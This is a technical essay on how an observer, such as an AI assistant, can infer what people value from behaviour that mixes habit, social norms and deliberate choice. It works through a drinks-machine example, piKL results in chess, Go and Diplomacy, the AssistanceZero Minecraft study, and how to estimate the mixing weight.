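Researchers disagree about what the task shows. In many versions, a mixture of the two systems fits the choices well. In others, planning accounts for most of the behaviour. Venditto and colleagues studied 20 rats that behaved mostly like planners, and they find the missing model-free influence puzzling because classic theories of dopamine predict it. They also found that the rats' strategies changed within a session, from exploring to exploiting what they had learned and finally to reduced engagement, which a single average weight would hide.

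It is also unclear whether the task measures habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that people with more working memory capacity behaved more like planners in the task (a correlation of 0.41). Someone who seems to act from habit may therefore just be struggling to keep track of the transitions.

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, test a different account, in which a habit is a sequence of actions that runs as a unit once started. A goal-directed process decides whether to start it, much as the people in Cundy and Filan's model choose among familiar skills. If this is right, starting a habit is evidence of what the person wants, even if the steps within it reveal little.

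In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) questions whether people keep averages of past rewards at all. The study reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants in total, including children and people with schizophrenia. Participants learned two to six pictures at a time, finding out by trial and error which of three keys went with each.

Each picture had two wrong keys. Each time a wrong key fails, someone who learns from rewards should become less likely to press it again. Participants behaved this way when they had few pictures to learn. With six pictures, participants in most of the datasets seemed to choose between the wrong keys without regard to which had failed more often. In two datasets, when participants made errors late in learning, they favoured the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

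The best explanation combined two processes. The first was working memory, which learns from a single trial but forgets quickly and can hold only a few pictures. The second was a slow, habit-like process that ignores outcomes. Each time someone presses a key in response to a picture, the strength H of that association changes to

H + α(1 − H),

whether or not the key was correct. With α = 0.1, an association that starts at one third reaches 0.40 after one press and 0.77 after ten.

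A habit like this cannot learn anything useful alone. In Collins's simulations of a task with two options, it did no better than chance. But when a simple memory of the latest rewards guided half of the choices, the habit came to favour the better option and looked much like ordinary reward learning. This happened because memory led to good choices, and the habit made the agent more likely to repeat them.

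Collins's model also includes a separate probability that a person lapses and acts uniformly at random, which improved the fit. This supports treating slips and habits as different.

Collins does not rule out reward averaging, since other tasks or other versions of reward learning might reveal it. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* provides partial support from a task in which people chose repeatedly among four keys. The best rule for the chosen key replaced its old value with the latest reward, as working memory would. But the same model also predicted that older rewards make people more likely to switch, which doesn't look like habit. Key presses learned in a few minutes are also weak evidence about a coffee habit that has lasted for years.

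Even so, the study suggests how a habit can carry information about a person's values without responding to them. The coffee habit at the drinks machine comes from the person having pressed the coffee button many times. They may have pressed it because they preferred coffee, or because the tea button was broken all winter. The habit is evidence of what they wanted then only to the extent that those wants produced it.

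### Social norms

Heitzig and Potham intend the default policy to reflect social norms as well as habits. For example, most people join the back of a queue without working out what would happen if they pushed in. In Heitzig and Potham's model, each person also has fixed beliefs about how others will behave and uses them to estimate the value of each action. Norms may also inform these beliefs.

An observer can infer different things from behaviour that follows a norm, depending on whether people follow it by default or because of their beliefs. If someone in Britain drives on the left by default, an observer learns nothing from this about what the driver wants. If the driver keeps left because of beliefs about other drivers, the norm affects Q. Driving on the right would probably end in a crash, so keeping left is evidence that the driver wants to avoid one. Neither explanation implies that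 the driver likes the left side of the road, but an observer who ignored the norm might think so and expect the driver to keep left in France.

Heitzig and Potham say that only the default policy, its weight and the beliefs about others in their model depend much on what a situation means. The rest follows from which actions lead to which outcomes. An AI system therefore needs another source of information about norms, and they suggest that systems based on language models can understand norms. They designed their account of human decisions mainly to give an AI the right incentives, so it is not strong evidence about how people follow norms.

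A norm is usually better evidence about a group than about the person following it. But it may reflect an old accident, such as which side of the road carts used to take, rather than what the group's members value.

### Behaviour imitated from data

A modeller can also build a default without a theory of why people act as they do, either by recording what people do in each situation and using the frequencies as π0, or by training a neural network to reproduce that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues describe this kind of imitation learning as cloning demonstrated behaviour.

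Cloning can predict behaviour very well, as it did for the Overcooked players, but it requires suitable recordings. Christiano and colleagues note that imitation does not directly apply to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with a body very unlike a human's.

The other difficulty is that recorded behaviour already includes deliberate choices. Suppose an observer records the tea drinker for several months and finds 52.3% coffee, 37.5% tea and 10.3% water. The observer uses these figures as the default policy and keeps ν = 0.6 and β = 2. The model now predicts these probabilities:

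| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person wants coffee | 0.628 | 0.267 | 0.104 |
| If the person wants tea | 0.356 | 0.540 | 0.104 |
| What the person does | 0.523 | 0.375 | 0.103 |

The first row is closer to what the person does. After 300 presses in these proportions, the observer would be almost certain that the person wants coffee, although the person wants tea. The default included the person's deliberate choices of tea, so the observer discounted them as evidence.

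Using recordings of other people avoids this mistake, but the observer then learns mainly from how the person differs from everyone else, so shared values are harder to see. If nobody in the office presses the button for coffee that tastes of cleaning fluid, the default already predicts that this person won't either, so avoiding it is weaker evidence that they dislike the coffee.

People also imitate each other. A visitor who doesn't know the machine may order whatever the person in front ordered. This reveals little about which drink the visitor likes, but it may show that they expect to like what others like.

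### When the default carries values

With a fixed π0, the observer discounts habitual behaviour when inferring what a person values. This works for the tea drinker, whose coffee habit conflicts with what they want. It can cause serious errors when people have good reasons for their defaults.

Suppose a second person uses the drinks machine. They have been sleeping badly and decide in January to give up coffee. At first they have to remind themselves to press water, but by March they do it without thinking. They now act out of habit 60% of the time, choosing water with probability 0.8 and coffee and tea with probability 0.1 each. The rest of the time, they stop to weigh the drinks in front of them and are tempted by coffee, which has a value of 1, while water and tea have a value of 0.

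The numbers are the same as in the original example, but the drinks are different. The second person presses water 52.3% of the time and coffee 37.5% of the time. An observer who correctly allows for the habit will conclude that this person wants coffee. The same method revealed the first person's taste for tea, but the second person's desire for coffee is a craving they formed the habit to resist.

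People often form habits because they don't trust themselves to consider the consequences every time they choose. The mistake may therefore not be in the values. If Q included the effect on the person's sleep, coffee would score badly and deliberate choice would favour water too, but this assumes that the person thinks about sleep every time they stand at the machine.

A better solution is to treat adopting the habit as a choice. Suppose the observer thinks that half of the people who care more about sleep than coffee would form a water habit, compared with one in ten of everyone else. Learning that a person has the habit then multiplies the odds that they care more about sleep by five. Dezfouli and Balleine's account fits this approach because it has a goal-directed process that selects habits. The observer still has to allow for habits that outlast their reasons. If the person starts sleeping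 well in June, they may keep pressing the water button for years.

Norms raise a similar problem. Imagine a walker who crosses a field every morning and shuts the gate without thinking, as the farmer relies on walkers to do. An observer who treats this as a default learns nothing from it about what the walker wants. Yet the walker might be horrified to find that they had left the gate open and let the sheep out onto the road. They don't particularly like closed gates, but they do want to be someone the farmer can rely on.

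Part of the value comes from not deciding afresh each time. Suppose the walker weighed the options every morning, with shutting the gate worth 1, leaving it open worth 0, and β = 2. They would leave it open about one morning in eight. The farmer is better off if the walker always shuts the gate out of habit, and a considerate walker may prefer to have that habit.

Heitzig and Potham's second route for norms doesn't quite cover this case, because it concerns what a person expects others to do, not what others expect of the walker. The observer would have to include the safety of the sheep, or the farmer's trust, in the walker's reward function. People may follow other norms without any such concern. The same walker might take off their hat when passing a church only because their father did.

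The mixture formula can handle both cases if the default policy depends on what the person values, so that π0(a) becomes π0(a | R). Heitzig and Potham let the default vary with the person's goal. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to learn from habitual actions as well as deliberate ones. But the observer has to specify which habits and norms people with different values would adopt, and can't tell just from seeing the gate shut every morning whether the walker is considerate or has simply been trained to shut it.

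## Ways of combining the two parts

The mixture formula adds the probability that habit produces an action to the probability that deliberate choice does. Modellers can also combine a default policy with the person's values in other ways. The choice of method changes the predicted behaviour, sometimes greatly, even when the habit and values are the same.

One alternative is to multiply:

π(a) = π0(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b π0(b) exp(βQ(b)).

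This rule starts with each action's default probability and raises or lowers it according to the action's value. It has no separate mixing weight, because β also sets how strongly the default counts. At β = 0 the person follows the default exactly, and as β grows the default matters less. If the default is uniform, it cancels out and leaves the ordinary softmax formula.

Another alternative is to average two scores and then apply softmax once:

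π(a) ∝ exp(β[wH(a) + (1 − w)Q(a)]).

Here H(a) is the strength of the habit, on the same scale as the action values, and w is its weight. Some analyses of the two-step task use average past rewards in place of H.

In the drinks machine example with β = 2, multiplying gives coffee a score of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, tea 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739, and water 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each score by their sum, 1.639, gives the probabilities. For the averaging rule, suppose the habit strengths alone would reproduce the default policy. Coffee's strength must then be 1.04 higher than the others', because exp(2 × 1.04) is about 8, the ratio of coffee's default probability to each of theirs. With w = 0.6, coffee scores 0.62 and tea 0.40 before the softmax.

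| Rule | Coffee | Tea | Water | Tea, if it were worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities (mixture, ν = 0.6) | 0.523 | 0.375 | 0.103 | 0.458 |
| Multiplying | 0.488 | 0.451 | 0.061 | 0.978 |
| Averaging values (w = 0.6) | 0.519 | 0.332 | 0.149 | 0.711 |

When tea is worth 1, someone watching the machine for an afternoon could hardly tell the rules apart. When it is worth 3, the person still presses tea less than half the time under the mixture rule, but almost every time under the multiplication rule.

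Under multiplication, the coffee habit works like a bonus of 1.04 on the value of coffee. Tea worth 1 is slightly below that bonus, and tea worth 3 is well above it. Averaging values works the same way, but reduces the bonus to 0.62 and tea's value to 40% of what it was. The main difference is therefore between mixing and multiplying.

### Habits that a person can overrule

The multiplying rule comes from work on how to choose well with limited capacity to think. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) proposed penalising a decision-maker for moving away from "an initial default policy", with a larger penalty for larger departures.

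In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) derive the size of this cost by treating thought as a search. The person draws options at random from a starting set until one lands in a smaller target set. The cost depends only on p, the target's share of the starting set, and rises as p shrinks. If the person searches in two stages, the costs of the stages add up, so the cost function f must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The only functions that meet both conditions have the form −(1/β) log p. Since the search takes 1/p draws on average, the cost grows with the logarithm of the average number of draws.

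Applying this cost to a whole policy gives the quantity that the person maximises:

Σ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π0(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy π departs from the default. Maximising the whole expression, subject to the probabilities adding to one, gives log π(a) = log π0(a) + βQ(a) + constant, which is the multiplying rule in logarithmic form.

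At the drinks machine, following the habit gives an average reward of 0.1, because it produces tea one time in ten, and incurs no penalty. Pressing tea every time gives a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log(10)/2, or about 1.15, so the person would do better to follow the habit. The best compromise is to press tea 45% of the time, which gives a reward of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.20. If tea were worth 3, pressing it every time would leave 1.85 after the penalty, compared with 0.3 from following the habit.

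People could follow this rule without doing any of the sums. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure in which the default policy suggests an action and the person accepts it with probability

exp(β(Q(a) − Q_max)),

where Q_max is the value of the best action. If the person rejects the suggestion, they draw another. At the drinks machine, coffee comes to mind 80% of the time but passes the check only 13.5% of the time, whereas tea always passes. The person goes through about 4.5 suggestions per drink, on average. If tea were worth 3, they would go through about 9.8, so they think harder when more is at stake.

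In the mixture, nothing can stop a habit once it has taken over, so the choice between the two rules depends on whether people can notice that a habit is about to go wrong and stop themselves. The mixture suits slips such as pressing the wrong button, because once the finger has landed it is too late to reconsider. It fits less well when someone raises a cup of cleaning fluid out of habit, because they can still notice the smell before drinking.

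Multiplying the two parts gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the default, however good the action is. Suppose the machine gets a hot chocolate button, and the default gives it zero probability because the person has never pressed it. Multiplying predicts that they never will, even if they love hot chocolate. Under the mixture, they can still discover it during the 40% of visits when they weigh the options. A modeller who builds the default from recorded behaviour and then multiplies must therefore give some probability to actions that nobody has recorded yet.

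### A ceiling that high stakes cannot lift

In a mixture with a fixed ν, the probability of action a always lies between νπ0(a) and νπ0(a) + 1 − ν. For tea at the drinks machine, these limits are 0.06 and 0.46. Raising tea's value from 1 to 3 moves its probability from 0.375 to 0.458. Raising it to a million would add only 0.002 more, and the person would still press coffee at least 48% of the time.

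The same limits apply when the habit is harmful. If a fault lowers the value of coffee to −3, a person modelled by the mixture still presses the coffee button 48% of the time, compared with about 0.24% if the two parts are multiplied. A real person might need a cup or two to notice the fault, but after that multiplication surely describes their behaviour better.

For occasional slips, the ceiling is harmless and probably correct. Someone who chooses between two options at random 10% of the time picks the better one at most 95% of the time. Participants in vision experiments who blink at the wrong moment do have such a ceiling. The same formula causes problems when a modeller uses it, with a large ν, for habits that people can interrupt.

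One fix is to let ν fall as the stakes rise, as it would if deliberating took effort and people did it only when it seemed worthwhile. Heitzig and Potham allow for this by letting ν depend on the situation and the person's goal. The ceiling then varies with the situation, but someone has to work out ν for each one.

A modeller can also use both rules, multiplying for habits and mixing for slips:

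π(a) = ν/k + (1 − ν) π0(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b π0(b) exp(βQ(b)),

where k is the number of actions. With ν = 0.03, the person presses tea worth 3 about 96% of the time, and presses the button for the contaminated coffee about 1.2% of the time, nearly always because of a slip.

### How much one answer can prove

The ceiling also limits how much an observer can learn from a single action. When the observer compares two reward functions, the evidence from an action is the ratio of its probabilities under each. In a mixture whose default is the same under both, this ratio can never exceed

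(νπ0(a) + 1 − ν) / (νπ0(a)) = 1 + (1 − ν) / (νπ0(a)).

At the drinks machine, one coffee press can multiply the odds by at most 1.83 and one tea press by at most 7.67, for any values and any β. The limit is lower for coffee because the habit already favours it.

Multiplication has no such limit. With the machine's original numbers and equal initial probabilities for the three drinks, a tea press raises the probability that the person wants tea to 0.85, compared with 0.65 in the mixture, and a coffee press raises the probability that they want coffee to 0.50, compared with 0.43. The observer learns more because it assumes that every press, even for coffee, has passed some kind of check. If the habit does bypass deliberation, this observer will be overconfident.

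The limit matters most when people compare two options, as they do when they judge video clips to train an AI. With the lapse rate of ν = 0.1 that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the probability that a person picks A over B stays between 0.05 and 0.95. One answer can therefore shift the odds by a factor of at most 0.95/0.05 = 19, compared with about 22,000 under pure softmax with a gap of βΔQ = 10.

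Suppose an observer believes at odds of 1,000 to 1 that B is better than A, and then sees the person pick A. Under a pure softmax model, the odds become 22 to 1 that A is better. If the model also allows for lapses, the observer gives A about a 2% chance of being better and assumes the person wasn't paying attention.

An observer this cautious needs more answers. If lapses are independent, n answers that agree can multiply the odds by up to 19 to the power n, so four can multiply them by up to about 130,000, more than the single answer does under pure softmax. But mice, and perhaps people, tend to lapse in runs, so their answers are not independent.

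Suppose that a lapsing person lapses for the whole questionnaire, which happens with probability 0.1, and that everyone else answers almost perfectly. If A is better, the chance of n answers in a row for A is 0.9 + 0.1 × (1/2)^n. If B is better, only a lapsing person would give those answers, and the chance is 0.1 × (1/2)^n. The ratio is

1 + 9 × 2^n,

so each further answer only about doubles the odds, where an independent one would multiply them by 19. It gets worse if the lapsing person chooses one option at random and then picks it every time, perhaps by leaning on the same key. The chance of n answers for A is then 0.95 if A is better and 0.05 if B is, however large n is.

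| Agreeing answers | Independent lapses | Lapsing throughout, at random | Lapsing throughout, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 361 | 37 | 19 |
| 4 | 130,321 | 145 | 19 |

Swapping the positions of the two options between questions helps, because a person who always presses the left key would then pick A only some of the time. Asking on different days or asking different people also makes it less likely that one spell of inattention explains all the answers.

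### When the switch happens

The questionnaire example shows that a mixture depends on how often the person switches between the default and deliberate choice, as well as on the value of ν. The person may switch at every action, at the start of an episode, or never, in which case some people always follow the default and others always choose deliberately.

All these versions predict the same probabilities for a person's first visit to the drinks machine, but they differ on the second. If the person switches between habit and choice independently on each visit, the chance of coffee stays at 0.523 whatever they pressed before. If instead 60% of people always act out of habit and 40% always choose deliberately, someone who presses coffee on the first visit is 92% likely to be acting out of habit, and their chance of pressing it again rises to 0.74.

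Heitzig and Potham apply their mixture at every action, so it also affects how the person plans. In their equations, the value of a situation depends on what the person is likely to do there, including what they do out of habit. For example, the walker who allowed for a 12% chance of a wrong turn at the fork took the short cut with probability 0.49. If habit also makes them turn the wrong way 30% of the time, the short cut is worth 1.23, compared with 1.8 for the main road, and they take the short cut with probability 0.36. An observer who ignored that people can anticipate their own habits might think the walker disliked the short cut.

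Switching at every action also makes long, purposeful sequences rare. With ν = 0.1, the chance that ten actions in a row come from deliberate choice is 35%. If the person switches only at the start of each ten-step walk, the chance is 90%.

Cundy and Filan's model of familiar skills works in episodes, with each routine running until it ends. Values still influence which routine starts, so the routines are not quite a default policy, but the model shows how much timing can matter.

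In one simulation, a taxi driver on a small grid liked certain streets and knew certain routes, and algorithms tried to infer the liked streets from the driver's journeys. One algorithm assumed that the driver made a fresh choice at every step, and it gave the true answer less and less probability as it saw more journeys. Another was told only which kinds of routes the driver might use. After five journeys, it gave the true answer a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the first algorithm.

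The benefit was smaller with real people. In the Wikispeedia data, the algorithm had to distinguish a player's target from a random article the same number of clicks away, so guessing would be right half the time. Allowing for routines raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. In the best-fitting model, players knew how to reach about 150 articles, which seems plausible for someone who reads widely. But Cundy and Filan removed games in which players used the back button, so the data left out some occasions when players changed their minds.

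A model also needs to account for differences between people. A single average strength for the default would describe a person of middling skill, and there may be few such people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses the multiplying approach with a range of strengths, so that some simulated players plan well and others mostly follow the default. All of them share the same default, learned from human play, which keeps their conventions recognisable.

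### Games in which the aim is known

Games are a good test of these rules because the modeller knows roughly what the players want, which is to win. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to imitate human players, used them as default policies, and combined each one with a search that looked several moves ahead. They called their method for games with simultaneous moves piKL-hedge, and later work uses "piKL" for the whole approach.

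The piKL method maximises expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the imitated policy, much as in Ortega and colleagues' theory. After t rounds of calculation, it chooses actions with a softmax over a weighted average of two scores, the total value of each action so far and the logarithm of its default probability. As t grows, the weights shift so that the result approaches the default multiplied by exp(average value / λ), which is the multiplying rule with β = 1/λ.

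In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used an existing method, Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more often and then plays moves in proportion to how often it explored them. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the result approximates a slightly different rule:

π(a) = π0(a) / (β(c − Q(a))),

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add to one. At the drinks machine this gives tea 0.585, rising to 0.853 if tea is worth 3. There is no ceiling, but bad actions die out more slowly than under the exponential rule. Making a very bad option ten times worse makes it about ten times rarer, whereas the exponential rule would all but eliminate it. The default also loses influence as the search goes on, rather as a habit might with longer thought.

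Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty didn't seem critical for their purposes. It could matter more to an observer inferring values, because a single surprising move would be much stronger evidence under the exponential rule.

The imitation networks were good at predicting human moves but played too weakly. The strongest chess network, trained on players rated from 1900 to 1999, fell hundreds of rating points short of them. Adding search made the networks play much better and also improved their predictions a little:

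| Players | Imitation alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The figures are the share of moves that each model ranked first. The gains are small but well above the margin of error of about 0.1 points. They are largest for the strongest chess players, whose moves were also best predicted with a weaker pull towards the default. This fits the idea that stronger players plan more, and suggests that the balance between habit and planning varies between people.

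Results were more mixed in the seven-player board game Diplomacy, where no setting of piKL clearly predicted people better than imitation did. Planning alone, without an imitated default, played well but predicted people badly. With a penalty weight of 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it played slightly better than planning alone and predicted people better.

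In all these games, adding values to a default made the model behave more like a competent person, though it improved move-by-move prediction only slightly. Jacob and colleagues didn't try averaging the two policies' probabilities, so their results don't show whether multiplying them works better.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest test of combined models for an AI that has to work out what a person wants. It uses an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. The person sees the plan of a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft and starts building it. The AI assistant can't see the plan, so it has to infer the plan from what the person builds and help build the house.

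The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten types of block, including air. This allows around 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct placement or removal earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect one loses 1.

AssistanceZero, an algorithm by Laidlaw and colleagues, trains the assistant by having it build thousands of houses with a simulated person. A neural network learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The assistant can therefore only learn to help the kind of person it trains with, so the researchers built eight models of the person and compared them.

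Two of the models only planned. One used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a bonus for randomness that approximates the softmax rule, and the other used AlphaZero, the algorithm known for mastering chess and Go. Three models only imitated people, using 18 recorded sessions of five people building houses. An expert player helped in half of the sessions. One model learned from the sessions without help, one from the sessions with help, and one from both. The last three models each added piKL's tree search to one of the imitators.

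The table gives the results for the planners and for the imitation and piKL models that learned from all the sessions. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability) over the actions people took, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy, building alone | Cross-entropy, with an assistant | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
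| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The planners worked much faster than people and predicted their actions very badly. A cross-entropy of 12.23 means that PPO typically gave people's actions a probability of about 1 in 200,000, compared with about 1 in 7 for imitation and piKL. People building a house pause, wander about and place blocks in their own order, and a model that assumes near-perfect efficiency gives all of this behaviour a very low probability.

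The imitation model predicted people's actions best but built more slowly than they did. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate, because each one leaves the model in a situation slightly less like those in the recordings. Adding search made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to that of real people.

The close match in speed is partly due to tuning. With less weight on imitation, piKL finished 82% of the house in ten minutes but predicted people less well, with a cross-entropy of 2.28 when building alone. With more weight on imitation, it predicted better, at 1.91, but finished only 65%. No setting was best on both measures, so the researchers chose one in between that did fairly well on each.

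Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, helping to finish more of the house with fewer actions by the simulated person. Those trained with the planners did worst. This is good evidence against modelling people purely as planners, but three of the eight models used for testing were themselves piKL models.

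In the study with real people, the researchers used the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in varying order.

| Assistant | Average rating for helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitating an expert human assistant | 1.7 |
| Trained with AssistanceZero and piKL | 3.1 |
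| Expert human assistant | 4.0 |

In the fourth condition, participants built without help. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

The study shows that an assistant trained on a combined model of a person can help real people. It doesn't show how much the combined model contributed, because no participant worked with an assistant trained on a planner alone or on imitation alone. The less helpful assistant was trained by a different method altogether, so its low rating is little evidence of which model of the person is best.

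The task also favoured the default policy. The imitation networks were given the plan of the house, so the default already depended on what the person wanted, as in π0(a | R). The participants had no goals to infer beyond completing the plan, and no old habit of building a different house.

The piKL results do not test the mixture formula, because piKL multiplies a default by a factor that depends on value. The team used the tree-search version of the rule for its final calculations, in which bad actions lose probability slowly. An ordinary search gives zero probability to any action it never explores, so a single such action by a real person would have made the cross-entropy infinite.

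A mixture would have avoided that problem, and its prediction error can be bounded from the published figures. A mixture that gives the default policy weight ν gives each action at least ν times its default probability, so its cross-entropy exceeds the default's by at most −log ν. With a weight of 0.9 on the imitation model and 0.1 on either planner, the cross-entropy would have been at most 2.00 for people building alone, about the same as piKL's 1.98, and at most 2.10 for people with an assistant, which is better than piKL's 2.20. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't try such a mixture, so it is an open question whether it would build at a human pace or train a useful assistant.

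## Estimating the mixing weight

Up to now the observer at the drinks machine has known that habit takes over 60% of the time. A real observer would have to estimate ν from the person's behaviour, along with β and the reward function. Suppose the observer at least knows the default policy, π0, perhaps from watching the person on mornings when they were barely awake. (Not knowing the default makes the problem harder.)

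If each action is an independent draw, the likelihood of a record of actions is the product, over all the actions, of

νπ0(a) + (1 − ν) softmax(βQ)(a).

The observer wants the ν, β and R that make this product as large as possible. If every press were labelled "habit" or "choice", the best estimate of ν would be the share labelled "habit", and the observer could fit the softmax formula to the rest. Since there are no labels, the observer can use a standard method called expectation-maximisation, which estimates the probability that each press was habit, uses those probabilities to re-estimate ν, β and R, and repeats.

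### Which presses came from habit

The first step uses Bayes' rule, with the current ν as the prior probability of habit. The probability that an action came from the default is

r(a) = νπ0(a) / (νπ0(a) + (1 − ν) softmax(βQ)(a)).

With the true numbers, the probability that a press for coffee came from habit is 0.48/0.523, or about 0.92. For tea, it is 0.06/0.375, or 0.16.

| Button | Presses per 1,000 | Probability of habit | Expected deliberate presses |
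|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 523 | 0.92 | 43 |
| Tea | 375 | 0.16 | 315 |
| Water | 103 | 0.58 | 43 |

The second step re-estimates the unknowns. The new ν is the average of r over all the presses, which here gives 0.6 again, as it should. To update the values, the observer fits the softmax formula to the presses in the last column, and finds that someone who weighed the options chose tea about seven times as often as coffee or water. (This gives only the product βQ, so the observer still has to fix the scale by convention.)

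The two steps never lower the likelihood, but the process can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The usual remedy is to start from several random points. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, maximised a similar likelihood by gradient descent. They found that more restarts led to better results, so in simulations they ran it 20 times and kept the run with the highest likelihood.

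Tasks with several steps take more computation, because every change to the reward function changes the action values. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists deal with this. The classic approach uses an outer loop that adjusts the rewards and an inner loop that calculates the action values again after each change. A popular shortcut first estimates how often people take each action in each situation, then uses those frequencies to avoid most of this recalculation. The shortcut is harder to use with a mixture, because it would need the frequencies of deliberate choices alone. If people also allow for their own habits when they plan, as in Heitzig and Potham's model, the action values depend on ν as well, so the observer can no longer update ν and the rewards separately.

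### Updating after each action

An observer who has to act while the person is still choosing can't wait for a thousand presses. A Bayesian observer instead keeps a probability for each possible ν and, after each action, multiplies it by the probability of that action under that ν.

Suppose β = 2 and the observer knows that the person wants tea. The observer starts with equal probabilities for ν = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the average estimate of ν is 0.5. Seeing the person press coffee once raises this average to 0.68, while seeing them press tea once would have lowered it to 0.32.

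Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, estimated β instead of the mixing weight. They programmed a small quadcopter to share a room with a walking person while keeping the estimated chance of a collision below 1%. The software assumed that the person was heading for a known goal and choosing each step by the softmax rule. After each step it updated the probabilities of about ten values of β, few enough to update in real time. It also evened out the probabilities slightly between steps, so that older steps counted for less.

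In one test, the person left the direct path to avoid spilled coffee that the robot's model did not include. A model with a fixed, high β would have kept predicting a straight walk to the goal. Updating β spread out the predictions, so the robot planned more cautiously.

The person in this test behaved sensibly, but the robot's model of their reward was wrong. Fisac and colleagues therefore interpret β as confidence in the model rather than as a measure of the person's rationality. Estimates of ν need the same caution, because ν will rise if someone who supposedly wants tea keeps pressing coffee, whether they do so out of habit or because they no longer want tea.

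### Many weights fit the same behaviour

Suppose the observer doesn't know which drink the person wants, and runs expectation-maximisation on the exact long-run frequencies of the three buttons, starting from the assumption that the person likes all three drinks equally. If ν starts at 0.1, it settles at about 0.13 and the algorithm infers that the person's favourite is coffee. If ν starts at 0.3, it settles at about 0.32 and the inferred favourite is tea. Both answers reproduce the frequencies exactly, so more data or more restarts wouldn't help the observer choose between them.

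The trouble is that there are more unknowns than facts. Three buttons give only two independent frequencies, since the third is whatever remains. The observer wants three numbers from them: ν, and how much the person likes coffee and tea compared with water. Writing p(a) for the observed frequency of action a, the observer can pick a ν, subtract the habitual presses, and attribute the rest to deliberate choice:

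softmax(βQ)(a) = (p(a) − νπ0(a)) / (1 − ν).

As long as every result is positive, some set of values will produce it. With β fixed at 2 and water at 0, different choices of ν give these values:

| Assumed ν | Inferred value of coffee | Inferred value of tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 (true) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | −1.34 | 1.05 |

The inferred favourite switches from coffee to tea as ν rises past about 0.21. At 0.65 the person seems to dislike coffee strongly, because habit alone would account for nearly all the coffee presses, which implies that they almost never choose coffee deliberately.

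The range stops soon after that, because p(a) can never fall below νπ0(a). Dividing by π0(a) gives

ν ≤ min p(a) / π0(a),

where the minimum is over all the actions that the default can produce. The ratio is 0.523/0.8 = 0.65 for coffee, 1.03 for water and 3.75 for tea, so ν can be at most about 0.65.

Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, give an example from astronomy, where a sample of stars from a distant galaxy also includes stars from the Milky Way. Astronomers have a good model of the Milky Way stars and want to know what share of the sample is from the distant galaxy. Without assumptions about the distant stars, they can only find a minimum for that share. Habit corresponds to the Milky Way stars here, so the minimum share for everything else gives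 a maximum for ν.

Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, show how far the limit lies above the truth. In the notation used here, it equals

ν + (1 − ν) × min softmax(βQ)(a) / π0(a).

The limit is close to the true ν if habit favours some action that the person almost never takes when weighing the options. For the tea drinker, the limit is 0.65 and the true value is 0.6. For someone with the same coffee habit who also wants coffee, the limit is 0.99. This person's behaviour looks almost the same as pure habit, so an observer could conclude that it reveals nothing about what they want.

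According to Zhu and colleagues, most algorithms for estimating mixture proportions return this upper limit as their estimate. The estimate is correct only if the known part sometimes produces something the unknown part never does. The softmax formula gives every action some probability, so it never quite meets this condition.

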